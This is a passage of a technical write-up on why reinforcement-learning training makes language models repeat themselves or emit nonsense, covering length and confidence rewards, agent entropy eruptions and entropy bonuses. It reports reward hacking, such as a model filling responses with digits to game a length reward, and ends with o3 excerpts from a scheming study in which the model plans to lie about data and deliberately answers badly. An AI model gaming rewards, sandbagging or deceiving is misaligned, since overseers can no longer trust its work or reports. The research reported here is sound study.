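In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that looking for repeated n-grams did more harm than good. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems using Python code. The model made 32 attempts at each problem, and the team kept 16 for the update. Among the correct attempts, they favoured those with few coding errors. In one experiment, they also made correct attempts with repeated n-grams less likely to be kept.

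This worsened the model's reasoning scores and had a bad effect on response length, though the report gives no figures. The team read the attempts the filter had marked as repetitive and found useful work among them. For example, the model sometimes ran two similar pieces of code with different inputs to check a result. The experiment changed which attempts the model learned from but left their rewards unchanged, so it doesn't directly test a penalty. But a penalty based on the same n-grams would also penalise this useful work.

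Shang and colleagues had more success with the length limit. *DAPO* suggests leaving truncated responses out of the update, since good reasoning may have run out of space. When Shang and colleagues tried this, the truncation rate went up. Many of the truncated responses were repetitive, and training no longer discouraged them. Counting them as failures reduced the repetition. During the first stage of training, the truncation rate rose above 10% several times and came down again without any special penalty.

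Training with the team's simple reward was stable until step 510, but then both the policy and the reward collapsed, and none of the fixes they tried worked. They suspect that the model had reached the limit of its ability, and they don't mention repetition as a cause.

### When a penalty is worth adding

A repetition penalty helps most when the reward itself includes a bonus for length, as in the Llama runs. Even there, it leaves the main cause of repetition in place, which a team can remove by dropping the bonus for long wrong answers. When the reward depends only on the answer, counting truncated responses as failures already deters endless loops, so a penalty is useful mainly against loops that end early enough for the model to guess the right answer.

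Some repetition in judgments is also legitimate. A careful judgment may apply the same criteria to both answers in nearly the same words and quote a passage twice. A filter with $N = 3$ would flag much of this, while one with $N = 40$ would mostly catch long quotations and real loops. None of these teams tested a judge, so anyone adding a repetition penalty to a judge would have to read a sample of the text it flags.

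Some nonsense contains little exact repetition for a filter to find. In Mukherjee's *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was minus the distance from that target:

$$R = -\,|20 - \text{length in characters}|$$

Less than 1% of the way through the data, the model was answering every post with 256 characters of nonsense, mostly random numbers. Every response then earned the same reward, -236, so every advantage was 0 and the model stopped improving.

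The reward for brevity probably led to strings of digits because it counted characters, while the length limit was 256 tokens. An English token averages about four characters, so a 100-token summary would earn about -380. A digit can be a token by itself, so filling the limit with digits produces only 256 characters and earns a better reward than a long summary. Mukherjee doesn't give this explanation, and the post doesn't show what the model wrote in between.

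If the digits were really random, a 40-token filter would have found nothing to penalise. Entropy might not have looked low either, since ten equally likely digits give 2.3 nats per token. Responses can receive identical rewards even when their text differs.

With no advantages left, only the KL penalty still affected the updates. The KL divergence, which had risen sharply as the model drifted into nonsense, fell back to about 0.05, but the reward stayed flat. The original model probably also tends to continue a string of digits with more digits, so the policy could move closer to the original model without writing any summaries.

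## Confidence rewards that ended in a single repeated character

Some methods reward the policy for being confident in its own text. Like length rewards, they favour repetition, because repetition raises that confidence directly. These methods don't need known answers. Language models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so training for confidence may also improve accuracy, and it often does at first. The known runs trained policies on mathematics and programming problems, but a team without labelled verdicts might train a judge the same way.

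### Why loops earn the most

The simplest reward of this kind is negative entropy. For a response of $T$ tokens it is

$$R = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution at token $t$. The reward can't exceed 0, which it reaches only if every token is certain.

A policy could raise this reward much more easily by repeating a phrase than by becoming more confident in each step of a solution, because each repetition makes the next more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Learning to Break the Loop* that a single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens, even when the sentence was made of random words. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.

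Suppose again that ordinary text averages 0.5 nats per token and looping text 0.01.

| Response | Total entropy (nats) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens of ordinary reasoning | 200 | -0.50 |
| The same 400 tokens, then a loop up to 8,000 | 276 | -0.035 |
| 8,000 tokens of loop | 80 | -0.01 |

The second response contains all the uncertainty of the first, but averaged over twenty times as many tokens. If it is in a GRPO group with seven ordinary responses whose rewards range evenly from -0.44 to -0.56, it gets an advantage of +2.57, while the most confident ordinary response gets about +0.01. Any useful difference in confidence among the ordinary responses hardly affects the update.

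A response can earn a confidence reward without containing an answer, so this reward, unlike a verdict reward, doesn't deter loops that hit the length limit.

### The test on Qwen2.5-1.5B

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, tested negative entropy on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model they expected to fail. It already wrote a lot of repetitive text, and when prompted in a chat format it solved only 0.2% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. The team trained it with GRPO on 7,500 competition problems, with negative entropy as the only reward. The repetition got worse, and after a few updates the model repeated the same character whatever the prompt.

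This run shows a reward making existing repetition take over a policy. It ended in both degenerate repetition and entropy collapse. It doesn't show a reward collapse, since a policy that is certain of every token earns nearly the maximum. It can't show much loss of accuracy either, because the model had little to lose. (The formula printed for this test would reward high entropy, but that must be a sign error, as the description and the outcome both fit a reward for low entropy.)

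A better starting model only delayed the decline. Qwen2.5-3B solved 67.3% of GSM8K problems before training. With the negative-entropy reward, it first improved, then got steadily worse over two passes through the data, while its responses grew longer.

Two related rewards failed by pushing response length in opposite directions. When the reward was the log-probability of the whole response, responses quickly became shorter, because every extra token can only lower the total. When this total was divided by the number of tokens, a long run of near-certain tokens raised the average, and the policy wrote overlong responses until training became unstable.

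### What self-certainty measures

Zhao and colleagues' own method, Intuitor, uses a different measure of confidence called self-certainty. It is the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution $U$ to the model's distribution $p_t$:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t) = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V}\ln\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big)$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary and $|V|$ is its size. Entropy weights each token by its probability, so it depends mostly on the likely tokens. Self-certainty weights all tokens equally, so it depends mainly on how little probability the model gives the unlikely ones. The two measures can conflict, as these values for a four-token vocabulary show.

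| Probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.5, 0.499, 0.0005, 0.0005 | 0.70 | 2.76 |

In the last row, the model divides nearly all its probability between two words. A negative-entropy reward penalises this, while self-certainty gives it the highest confidence score of the three. Training on self-certainty therefore puts less pressure on a policy to remove real choices from its text, which may be why the policy is less prone to loops. Zhao and colleagues instead cite earlier findings that self-certainty is less biased towards long responses. Loops are still possible under either explanation, because a near-certain token scores well on both measures and self-certainty has no upper limit.

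Still, changing the measure made repetitive text rarer in Qwen2.5-1.5B's output and raised its GSM8K score from 0.2% to 71.1%, close to the 74.7% it reached with GRPO and true answers. The KL penalty doesn't seem to explain the stability, because Qwen2.5-3B trained with self-certainty scored 59.8% on MATH-500 without the penalty and 61.2% with a coefficient of 0.005.

These runs were short, though, with 58 updates in one pass through the data, and self-certainty failed under other conditions. When a frozen copy of the starting model supplied the scores, the policy learned by about update 100 to append an already solved problem to its answer, and accuracy collapsed. Computing the scores with the current policy avoided this, but models with 7 and 14 billion parameters still collapsed at the start of training under the original settings. The team had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning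 rate and sample more responses per problem. Training on incomplete questions could also bring repetition back.

### Long loops and short answers in code

Self-certainty did worse in longer runs. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 reasoning model, on 6,753 programming problems. They compared four rewards: negative entropy, self-certainty, average log-probability, and the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. The default settings were 16 responses per problem, a limit of 8,192 tokens and no KL penalty.

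All four rewards initially raised scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but the gains later faded or reversed. With the self-certainty reward, the score peaked at 15.2% around step 50 and fell to 9.3% by step 200. The table shows the negative-entropy runs.

| Negative-entropy run | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Final length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: groups of 16, one pass over each batch | 16.6% | 13.9% | about 8,100 |
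| Groups of 12 | 15.4% | 12.9% | under 1,400 |
| Groups of 8 | 14.9% | 13.1% | under 1,400 |
| KL penalty of 0.005 | 16.0% | 12.7% | about 1,038 |
| Three passes over each batch | 15.8% | 8.3% | about 8,174 |

The run with three passes failed worst. Its responses almost filled the length limit. Its trajectory entropy, the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens it wrote, was about 0.007, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 99.3%. A policy trained with GRPO on real test results had a trajectory entropy of about 0.92, or a typical token probability of 40%.

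Jin and colleagues call these long outputs degenerate but print no examples and give no repetition figure for this run. Outputs of eight thousand tokens at 99.3% certainty are hard to explain without loops, but that is an inference. They measured severe repetition in another experiment, when they trained directly on 279 benchmark problems. Rewarding the gap between the top two tokens led to a repetition ratio of 0.18, compared with under 0.05 for the other three rewards.

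Pipis and colleagues had found that the starting model looped in 76% of its responses to competition mathematics problems at low temperature, but that looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures. Jin and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, but training for confidence sharpens the model's output distribution much as a lower temperature does, so it may have brought out loops that the model already tended to write.

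The effect of group size is less clear than it appears in the table. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference between long and short outputs to the strength of the training signal, which larger groups increase. But in their main comparison, outputs from the default runs for all four rewards had shrunk to between 731 and 1,049 tokens by step 100. The negative-entropy run in the table ended near 8,100 tokens at step 160, and they don't reconcile the two results. Some runs with smaller groups also lasted for far fewer steps, so their short answers may be an earlier stage of the same failure. For self-certainty, these runs lasted 70 and 80 steps, against 200 for the default.

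The same problem affects the comparison of KL penalties. With negative entropy, the penalty seemed to replace long outputs with short ones and did not improve accuracy. With two of the other rewards, it raised final accuracy slightly, from 13.9% to 14.2% and from 13.3% to 14.1%. The penalty therefore helped more than expected from the arithmetic for long loops, but the self-certainty run with the penalty stopped at step 80, so some of the apparent benefit may come from stopping early.

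Repeated updates are dangerous mainly because of what they reinforce. With three passes, the self-certainty run fell to 9.2% in 103 steps, about half as many as it took with one pass. GRPO trained on real test results, also with three passes but with a different clipping setting, rose to 17.7%.

Some policies taken from partway through confidence training recovered after 40 steps of GRPO on real test results. A self-certainty policy taken at step 50 reached 15.1%, about the same as GRPO from scratch, but one taken at step 105 reached only 12.0%. A negative-entropy policy taken at step 105 recovered to 14.8%.

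### When early gains turn into collapse

Confidence training mostly strengthens answers that the model already prefers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show this most clearly for majority voting, where a response earns 1 if it gives the most common answer in its group and 0 otherwise. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) If the policy gives the majority answer with probability $p$, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ gives it with probability

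$$p^{*} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

This adds $1/\beta$ to the log-odds of the majority answer, whether or not it is right. A real update makes only part of this change, but later updates push in the same direction. In tests on four single problems, the majority answer's share of responses rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

He and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident in its top answer without changing whether that answer was right. Training therefore helps while the model's confident answers are mostly right, and leads to collapse when it increasingly reinforces wrong ones. When the reward comes from majority voting, it keeps rising during a collapse while true accuracy falls.

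The timing of collapse varied widely between models. In a study by He and colleagues, a run counted as collapsed once fewer than 1% of its majority-vote rewards agreed with the true ones. This took 34 steps for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 383 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with true answers. The team concludes that the model's starting knowledge, not engineering choices, determines the timing.

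Their own tests suggest that both matter. Splitting each batch of 64 problems into single-problem updates made the 1.7-billion-parameter model collapse within 20 steps. With groups of 32 it collapsed within 180 steps, and with groups of 16 within 220, while groups of 8 or fewer stayed stable for the whole pass through the data. A KL penalty delayed collapse by about 40 steps. Even the most stable settings failed after roughly 1,000 steps. The settings greatly changed when models failed, but different models still failed in much the same order.

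Training with majority voting collapsed on sets of 512 or more problems but stayed stable for 600 steps on sets of 32 or 128. The policy stayed closer to its starting point on the small sets, perhaps because it learned those particular answers without changing how it wrote in general.

The form of the failure again depended on the reward. Multiplying the token probabilities together led to very short responses, while negative entropy and average log-probability led to padding with repeated text. Self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly and didn't collapse within one pass. Self-certainty's slow decline conflicts with its steep fall in Jin and colleagues' main runs, but they also found an exception on Qwen3-4B, where it reached 41.5% on LiveCodeBench, ahead of the 34.6% from GRPO with real tests. The reward may be safe for some models over some number of steps, but neither study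 gives a way to find that number without running the training.

A majority-voting reward would be especially easy for a judge with two possible verdicts to satisfy, although neither study tested this. A judge that always answered "A" would match the majority on every pair and earn the full reward, whatever its reasoning contained.

### A falling entropy curve

An alarm for rising entropy would not have gone off while the code policies filled their responses with near-certain text. In the agent runs of *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), by contrast, degenerate text came with rising entropy. Under a negative-entropy reward, the reward chart would not reveal the problem either, because it plots the same values as the entropy chart with the sign reversed.

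A lower limit on entropy would catch these loops, but it must be set carefully because ordinary reinforcement learning also lowers entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, explains that reinforcing successful tokens concentrates the distribution, so the policy explores less and reinforces an even narrower set of responses. Low entropy also does not by itself indicate repetition. Some of the code policies that collapsed to about 1,000 tokens had a trajectory entropy of only 0.12 to 0.14. Response length distinguished them from the policies that ran to the length limit.

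## Entropy explosions in agents and under entropy bonuses

The repeated text that appeared in agents while entropy was rising needs a different explanation from the loops that confidence rewards produced. An agent is a language model that works over several turns. In each turn, it writes reasoning, gives a command to a tool or simulated environment, and reads the result. The rewards in these runs depended on finishing the task and included no bonus for length or confidence. The repetition seems to have come from the penalties on failed rollouts.

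### Household chores and online shopping

The main runs in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* used two simulated environments. In AlfWorld, the agent does household chores by text command, such as heating an object and putting it away, in at most 25 steps. In WebShop, it has up to 10 steps to search a catalogue of over 1.1 million products and buy one that fits a request. The reward was 10 for success and 0 for failure, with 0.1 subtracted for format errors. The team trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used GRPO with groups of eight, and GIGPO, a variant that compares individual steps as well as whole rollouts. These runs included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01.

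Entropy first fell as the agents learned the required format and stopped giving invalid commands. The Llama models couldn't produce valid rollouts without some earlier training on agent data, which shortened or removed this phase. Entropy then rose sharply, often while the reward stalled or dropped. Later it came back down, and the cycle began again. The team calls these recurring explosions "eruptions" and contrasts them with training on single-response mathematics, where entropy usually falls and stays low.

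*Long-MDR* (2026) reports the opposite problem in research agents that use tools over 75 or more turns. Their entropy dropped sharply while the reward could still improve.

### How penalising failures can raise entropy

The explanation for the eruptions has three steps, each with its own lemma. The first concerns how an update on one rollout spills over to another. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of rollout $i$, which is the direction in which the weights must move to make that rollout more likely. When training pushes rollout $j$ down, the log-probability of rollout $i$ changes in proportion to the inner product $\langle g_i, g_j \rangle$. One part of this product is

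$$\sum_{k,k'} \alpha_{k,k'}\,\langle h_{i,k},\, h_{j,k'} \rangle$$

Here $h_{i,k}$ is the model's internal state just before it writes token $k$ of rollout $i$, and $\alpha_{k,k'}$ measures how similar the two tokens' corrections to the output probabilities are. The rest of the product depends on the other layers of the network. If the internal states are similar and the tokens match, lowering one rollout's probability lowers the other's too. When the tokens differ, $\alpha$ can be negative, so similar states aren't enough.

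Good and bad agent rollouts look alike, with the same format, similar pages and many of the same commands. The team found that the average internal states of successful and failed rollouts overlapped heavily, and that agent rollouts clustered more tightly than responses to ordinary chat prompts.

The second lemma adds up these effects over a group of $G$ rollouts. If $c_j$ is the average inner product between $g_j$ and all the gradients in the group, then

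$$\text{average change in log-probability} \;\propto\; \sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j\, c_j$$

The whole group becomes less likely on average if the failed rollouts have large enough values of $c_j$. For example, suppose a group has one success with an advantage of +1 and one failure with an advantage of -1. If their gradients have lengths 1 and 2 respectively and an inner product of 1.5, the log-probability of the successful rollout changes by $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so it becomes less likely despite its positive advantage. In a group of two, this can happen only if the failed rollout has the larger gradient, because the inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths. The failed rollout may well have the larger gradient if its text is longer or less probable.

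The team measured $c_j$ around one eruption in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WebShop. Before the eruption, rollouts with negative advantages had the larger values. Afterwards, this pattern was much weaker and partly reversed. The explanation predicts this order, but the evidence comes from a single eruption.

Other work supports the second step more directly. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) introduced the term "lazy likelihood displacement" for cases where training makes a correct response less likely, or barely more likely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) tested for it in agents that answer questions with a search engine. For each question, the team reset the model, applied one GRPO update and remeasured the log-probability of the responses. Between iterations 120 and 140, more than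 half of the samples became less likely. Entropy rose sharply before the collapse in both versions of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model they tested.

The last lemma connects this loss of probability to entropy. For a distribution $\pi$ over whole responses $y$,

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\log \pi(y),\; \frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y)\right)$$

When likely responses lose probability and unlikely ones gain it, the covariance is negative and entropy rises. The following example has three possible responses. The update lowers the probability of the most likely one and divides the freed probability between the other two in proportion to their previous probabilities.

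| Response | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| The usual valid response | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| A valid alternative | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| A response that repeats its sentences | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Entropy of the distribution (nats) | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The formula predicts a rise of 0.078 nats, but the true rise is 0.073 because the formula is exact only for very small steps. The repetitive response has become a fifth more common even though it received no reward.

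If the update had instead cut the repetitive response from 0.05 to 0.03, entropy would have fallen to 0.56. Penalising likely text therefore raises entropy, while penalising unlikely text lowers it. Rewards have the opposite effects, so reinforcing text that is already likely lowers entropy. This agrees with *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of entropy collapse in mathematics training.

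An eruption also seems to limit itself. As probability spreads out, the policy samples more varied rollouts, which interfere less with each other. Successful rollouts then regain probability and entropy falls. But as the policy settles on them, its rollouts become similar again, and another eruption can start.

### Duplicated sentences and the SEAL loss

The team tracked repetition by sampling 1,024 rollouts at various checkpoints and measuring the share of sentences that occurred more than once in the same response. This share rose during eruptions, under both GRPO and GIGPO. The WebShop agents also more often chose product attributes that weren't on the page. The paper plots these changes but gives no percentages in the text.

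The agents were probably confident while they copied a sentence and uncertain elsewhere, which the average entropy would hide. Exact copies would be unlikely if entropy were high throughout. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the chance of copying a given 15-token sentence exactly is 0.003%, compared with 86% at 0.99 per token. The paper doesn't report entropy separately for the duplicated sentences, so this difference in confidence is an inference.

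Bad behaviours that appeared during an entropy eruption often outlasted it and sometimes increased while entropy was falling. The team's explanation is that an agent can repeat its sentences and still buy the right product. Training would then reinforce these pseudo-positive samples, as in the PURE run, although here rising entropy had first caused the repetition. The team didn't test this explanation by withholding the reward from repetitive successes. There is also clearer evidence of persistence for format errors than for duplicated sentences, which rose and fell with entropy according to the appendix.

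In the worst case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on WebShop, the reward collapsed to zero after an eruption.

To prevent eruptions, the team added a loss called SEAL (Separation-Enhanced Agent Learning). A small classifier reads the policy's internal state at each token and predicts whether the token comes from a successful rollout. Training the policy to make this prediction easier pushes the internal states of successes and failures apart, which should reduce the spillover between them. The classifier isn't needed once training ends. The table gives success rates for GRPO with and without SEAL.

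| Model and task | GRPO | GRPO with SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, WebShop | 0% | 79.69% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, WebShop (mean of three runs) | 67.11% | 76.95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop (mean of three runs) | 76.95% | 77.73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AlfWorld (mean of three runs) | 91.29% | 94.23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlfWorld (mean of three runs) | 82.20% | 83.40% |

SEAL kept the smallest model from collapsing, but GIGPO also avoided the collapse without SEAL, reaching 75.00% on the same task. The three-run averages don't include this model. For Qwen2.5-7B, both gains are smaller than the variation between runs.

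SEAL also shrank the entropy spikes and reduced duplicated sentences on WebShop, in both models where the team measured them. This fits the interference explanation, but the extra loss might have steadied training in some other way. A control with shuffled success labels could help rule that out.

### Search agents that lost ordinary language first

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, give the clearest account of when repetition appears in such a collapse. They trained agents to answer questions that often need facts from several Wikipedia articles, with up to four searches per question. The reward measured how many words the agent's answer shared with the reference answer, and was 0 if the format was wrong.

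The text first degenerated into a mixture of letters and symbols from many scripts, and later into word-level repetition, mostly of the tag that opens the agent's reasoning or of the character that stands in for unreadable text. In one printed example, an endless run of the opening tag immediately follows a sensible sentence about a submarine.

Entropy rose as the text became garbled, then fell as it became repetitive. The pattern was clearest in the third and fourth searches. The policy was moving from one kind of broken text to another, so the fall in entropy was not a sign of recovery.

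Wu and colleagues count a run as collapsed if its average reward reaches 98% of its peak and later stays below 80% of the peak for five steps in a row. The table shows the step at which this happened for plain GRPO and three attempted fixes.

| Model (length of run) | GRPO | Dropping rollouts with empty turns | Protecting the likelihood of good responses | CalibAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (205 steps) | 58 | 65 | No collapse | No collapse |
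| Qwen2.5-3B (410 steps) | 292 | 310 | No usable model | No collapse |
| Llama-3.2-3B (205 steps) | 40 | 54 | No collapse | No collapse |

Dropping rollouts that had a turn with neither a search nor an answer only delayed the collapse. The likelihood method, from *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, adds a term that stops training from lowering the probability of responses with zero or positive advantage. It worked on two models, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model never began to learn properly with it. The main runs had no KL penalty, and adding one didn't prevent collapse.

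CalibAdv, the team's own method, is based on their finding that negative advantages outweighed positive ones through almost the whole run. This can happen even though GRPO's advantages sum to zero over a group, because each advantage applies to every token in its rollout. Failed rollouts can therefore carry more total weight if they are longer or involve more searches. Many of the penalties were also undeserved. For Qwen2.5-7B, 44% of the penalised search steps had retrieved only documents that successful rollouts also found.

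The team added the method's three changes one at a time. They counted an output as nonsense if its perplexity was above 50, meaning that its tokens had, on average, a probability of less than 1 in 50.

| Qwen2.5-7B run | Average F1 | Nonsense outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.15 | Run collapsed |
| With the opening tag supplied in the prompt | 52.63 | 7.37% |
| And smaller penalties for useful searches | 56.25 | 6.66% |
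| And equal total weight for rewards and penalties on the final answer | 56.70 | 0.00% |

Supplying the opening tag removes it from the update. Otherwise, because every rollout begins its reasoning with that tag, successes raise its probability and failures lower it. Among clipped tokens, two pieces of the tag appeared 5,486 and 5,433 times, while no token outside the tag appeared more than 40 times. Supplying the tag let the run finish, but entropy still rose.

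Reducing the penalties for useful searches could have encouraged an agent to keep repeating the same successful search to avoid punishment. Wu and colleagues therefore kept the full penalty whenever the reasoning closely resembled an earlier step or more than one retrieved document was a duplicate.

The balance between rewards and penalties gives the best evidence about the cause, because the team varied it directly. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, weighting penalties more than rewards degraded the language and eventually led to collapse. Weighting rewards more kept training stable but lowered the reward the model could reach.

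The three-response example suggests why entropy first rose and then fell. Early on, the policy mostly writes ordinary language, so penalties make likely text less likely and entropy rises. Once the text is garbled, the sampled tokens are mostly improbable ones, and penalising those lowers entropy. When an update lowers one token's score, it also raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so a token at 0.1 gets ten times the boost of one at 0.01. Over many updates, this could concentrate probability on whatever was already common, such as the opening tag. Wu and colleagues propose a similar account.

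The probability of the sampled tokens kept falling after the entropy peak, which fits less well with a policy settling into loops, since such a policy should give its repeated tokens high probability. The averages may have mixed looping rollouts with garbled ones.

### What an entropy bonus does

Researchers can also cause an entropy explosion while trying to prevent a collapse. An entropy bonus adds the average entropy of the response, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$, to the training objective:

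$$J = J_{\text{reward}} + \beta\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with this bonus. Entropy had exploded by step 40 with $\beta = 0.005$ but did not explode with $\beta = 0.001$. Before training, a few sensible words held almost all the probability for the first token of an answer. After the explosion, the probability was spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary, and the model produced a meaningless string of tokens with high entropy at almost every position.

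Jiang and colleagues attribute entropy explosions to the size of the vocabulary and the length of the responses. Suppose the model is certain of the next token, and training moves 1% of the probability elsewhere. If the 1% goes to one sensible alternative, entropy rises by 0.056 nats. If it spreads evenly over 150,000 other tokens, entropy rises by 0.175 nats. The bonus therefore rewards spreading probability over random tokens about three times as much as moving it to a sensible alternative.

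Even a small chance of drawing a stray token at each position adds up over a long response. Responses in this run could be up to 3,072 tokens long. If the chance is 0.01% per position, about 26% of full-length responses contain at least one stray token, and if it is 0.1%, about 95% do. After a stray token, the model is continuing text unlike its usual input, so its next prediction is less certain and another stray token becomes more likely. Jiang and colleagues suggest this chain reaction as a possible cause but didn't test it separately.

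Changes in entropy may also reinforce themselves from one update to the next. *STARE* (2026) proves, under a simplifying approximation, that when the weights in the update stay fixed, a rise in entropy makes a further rise easier and a fall makes a further fall easier. The paper presents the upward feedback as a way to recover from entropy collapse, but it could also raise entropy too far.

The team's fix, SIREN, measures entropy only over plausible tokens at the most uncertain positions. It also pulls entropy towards its starting level instead of always rewarding higher entropy. This second change mattered most, because without it entropy rose too high even at $\beta = 0.0001$, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 46.1% to 30.6%.

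Verma (2026), in the guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, reports the same difficulty in a 4-billion-parameter search agent. Without any control, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. A large entropy bonus turned the output into incoherent noise. The guide gives two accounts of what happened with a smaller bonus. In one, entropy collapsed again, and in the other, it exploded more slowly. Raising the upper clipping limit only delayed the collapse.

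Verma concludes that no fixed bonus can work, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training. Two failed settings are weak evidence for such a general claim, but other results also support it. Jiang and colleagues' safe setting of 0.001 did little to keep entropy up. Jin, Gao and their co-authors had more success with a coefficient that adjusts itself and applies only when entropy is below a chosen level. Entropy then stayed near that level while accuracy on a mathematics competition kept improving. *Long-MDR* uses a stronger bonus only after a collapse, once training has gone back to a checkpoint from before it.

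The fix that worked for Verma was Clip-Cov, which acts on the covariance. It leaves out of the update the few tokens where high probability and high advantage coincide most strongly, because these lower entropy fastest. With Clip-Cov, entropy oscillated by smaller and smaller amounts, moving from about 0.73 to 0.64 by step 750. The agent's accuracy is less certain. Its best score on one question set was 66.7%, measured on about 36 questions, but two later tests on 500 questions gave 55.6% and 44.0%.

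### Repetition first, entropy first or a common cause

Repetition could come before the entropy explosion. A faulty reward would make loops common while entropy fell, and entropy would explode only when training began to penalise the loops. The runs with length rewards, confidence rewards and matched critiques show loops becoming common as entropy falls. Verma also lists repetition as a separate failure from entropy collapse and attributes it to rewards that a model can exploit by repeating itself. A later explosion is plausible because loops that dominate the policy have high probability, and penalising high-probability text raises entropy. But no known run shows rewarded loops followed by an entropy explosion. This may have happened in the PURE run, but its published curves don't include entropy. GRPO also can't penalise loops once every rollout in a group loops and fails, because all the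 advantages are then zero.

The bonus experiments give the strongest evidence that entropy rises first, because the researchers raised it on purpose and the text became incoherent. They do not describe repetition, though, which is unsurprising because the bonus discourages predictable loops. In Wu and colleagues' search agents, repetition did follow the rise in entropy, and it became dominant as entropy fell. The AlfWorld and WebShop runs are harder to interpret because duplicated sentences and entropy rose together.

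Badly balanced penalties could also cause both the entropy spikes and the repetition. Giving rewards and penalties equal weight removed the nonsense from the search agents' outputs, and SEAL reduced both the entropy spikes and the duplicated sentences. These results show that the penalties matter, but not whether they cause repetition directly or only by raising entropy first. Either way, the agents could start repeating themselves without being rewarded for it. Rewarding successful outputs that contain repetition would then explain only why the repetition continued.

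The R1-Reward judge may belong with this last group, since its developers blamed oversized penalties for the garbled text. Whether other judges face the same risk is unclear. A judge usually writes a single response, and *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* treats eruptions as a problem of agents that act over many turns. But two judgments can be almost identical until one ends in "A" and the other in "B", so right and wrong rollouts may be even more alike in judges than in agents. Khalifa and colleagues found that inaccurate judgments often ran longer than accurate ones. With per-token averaging, the penalties would then outweigh the rewards, much as they did in the search agents. None of these studies measured the balance of penalties and rewards in a judge.

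## Repeated words in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3

The search agents and the PURE policy collapsed as their text became repetitive. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, also repeats words in its chain of thought, yet it worked well enough for OpenAI to deploy it. So a policy can produce some degenerate repetition without visibly collapsing. It is much less certain whether a reward caused the repetition in o3. The model wasn't trained specifically as a judge, and OpenAI has published no reward or entropy curves for its training.

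### What o3 wrote

The excerpts of o3's reasoning come from a September 2025 report by Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, who tested models for scheming (secretly working against the people who instruct them). Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* quotes fragments such as "disclaim disclaim" and "synergy customizing illusions" from a passage in which o3 plans to lie about scientific data.

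*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reproduces longer passages. In one, o3 has deliberately answered questions badly and must state whether it did so. It writes "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, followed by "Ok I'm going insane" and a suggestion to step back, then returns to the task. This loop ended by itself, unlike those in other runs that continued to the length limit.

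According to the report, "marinade" appeared 8,344 times as often in o3's reasoning about science questions as in ordinary human text. In a comment on a later post by 1a3orn, *The unintelligibility is ours*, a reader puts the figure for "overshadow" at up to 60,000 times. Even at such multiples, a word can make up a small share of the text. For example, a word that normally occurs once in ten million words would occur about once in 1,200 at 8,344 times that rate.

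These figures are word counts, so they don't show how many responses contained a long repetition. 1a3orn had suspected that the published excerpts were one-in-a-thousand oddities, but withdrew that suspicion after seeing the counts.

### Leftovers from rewarded answers

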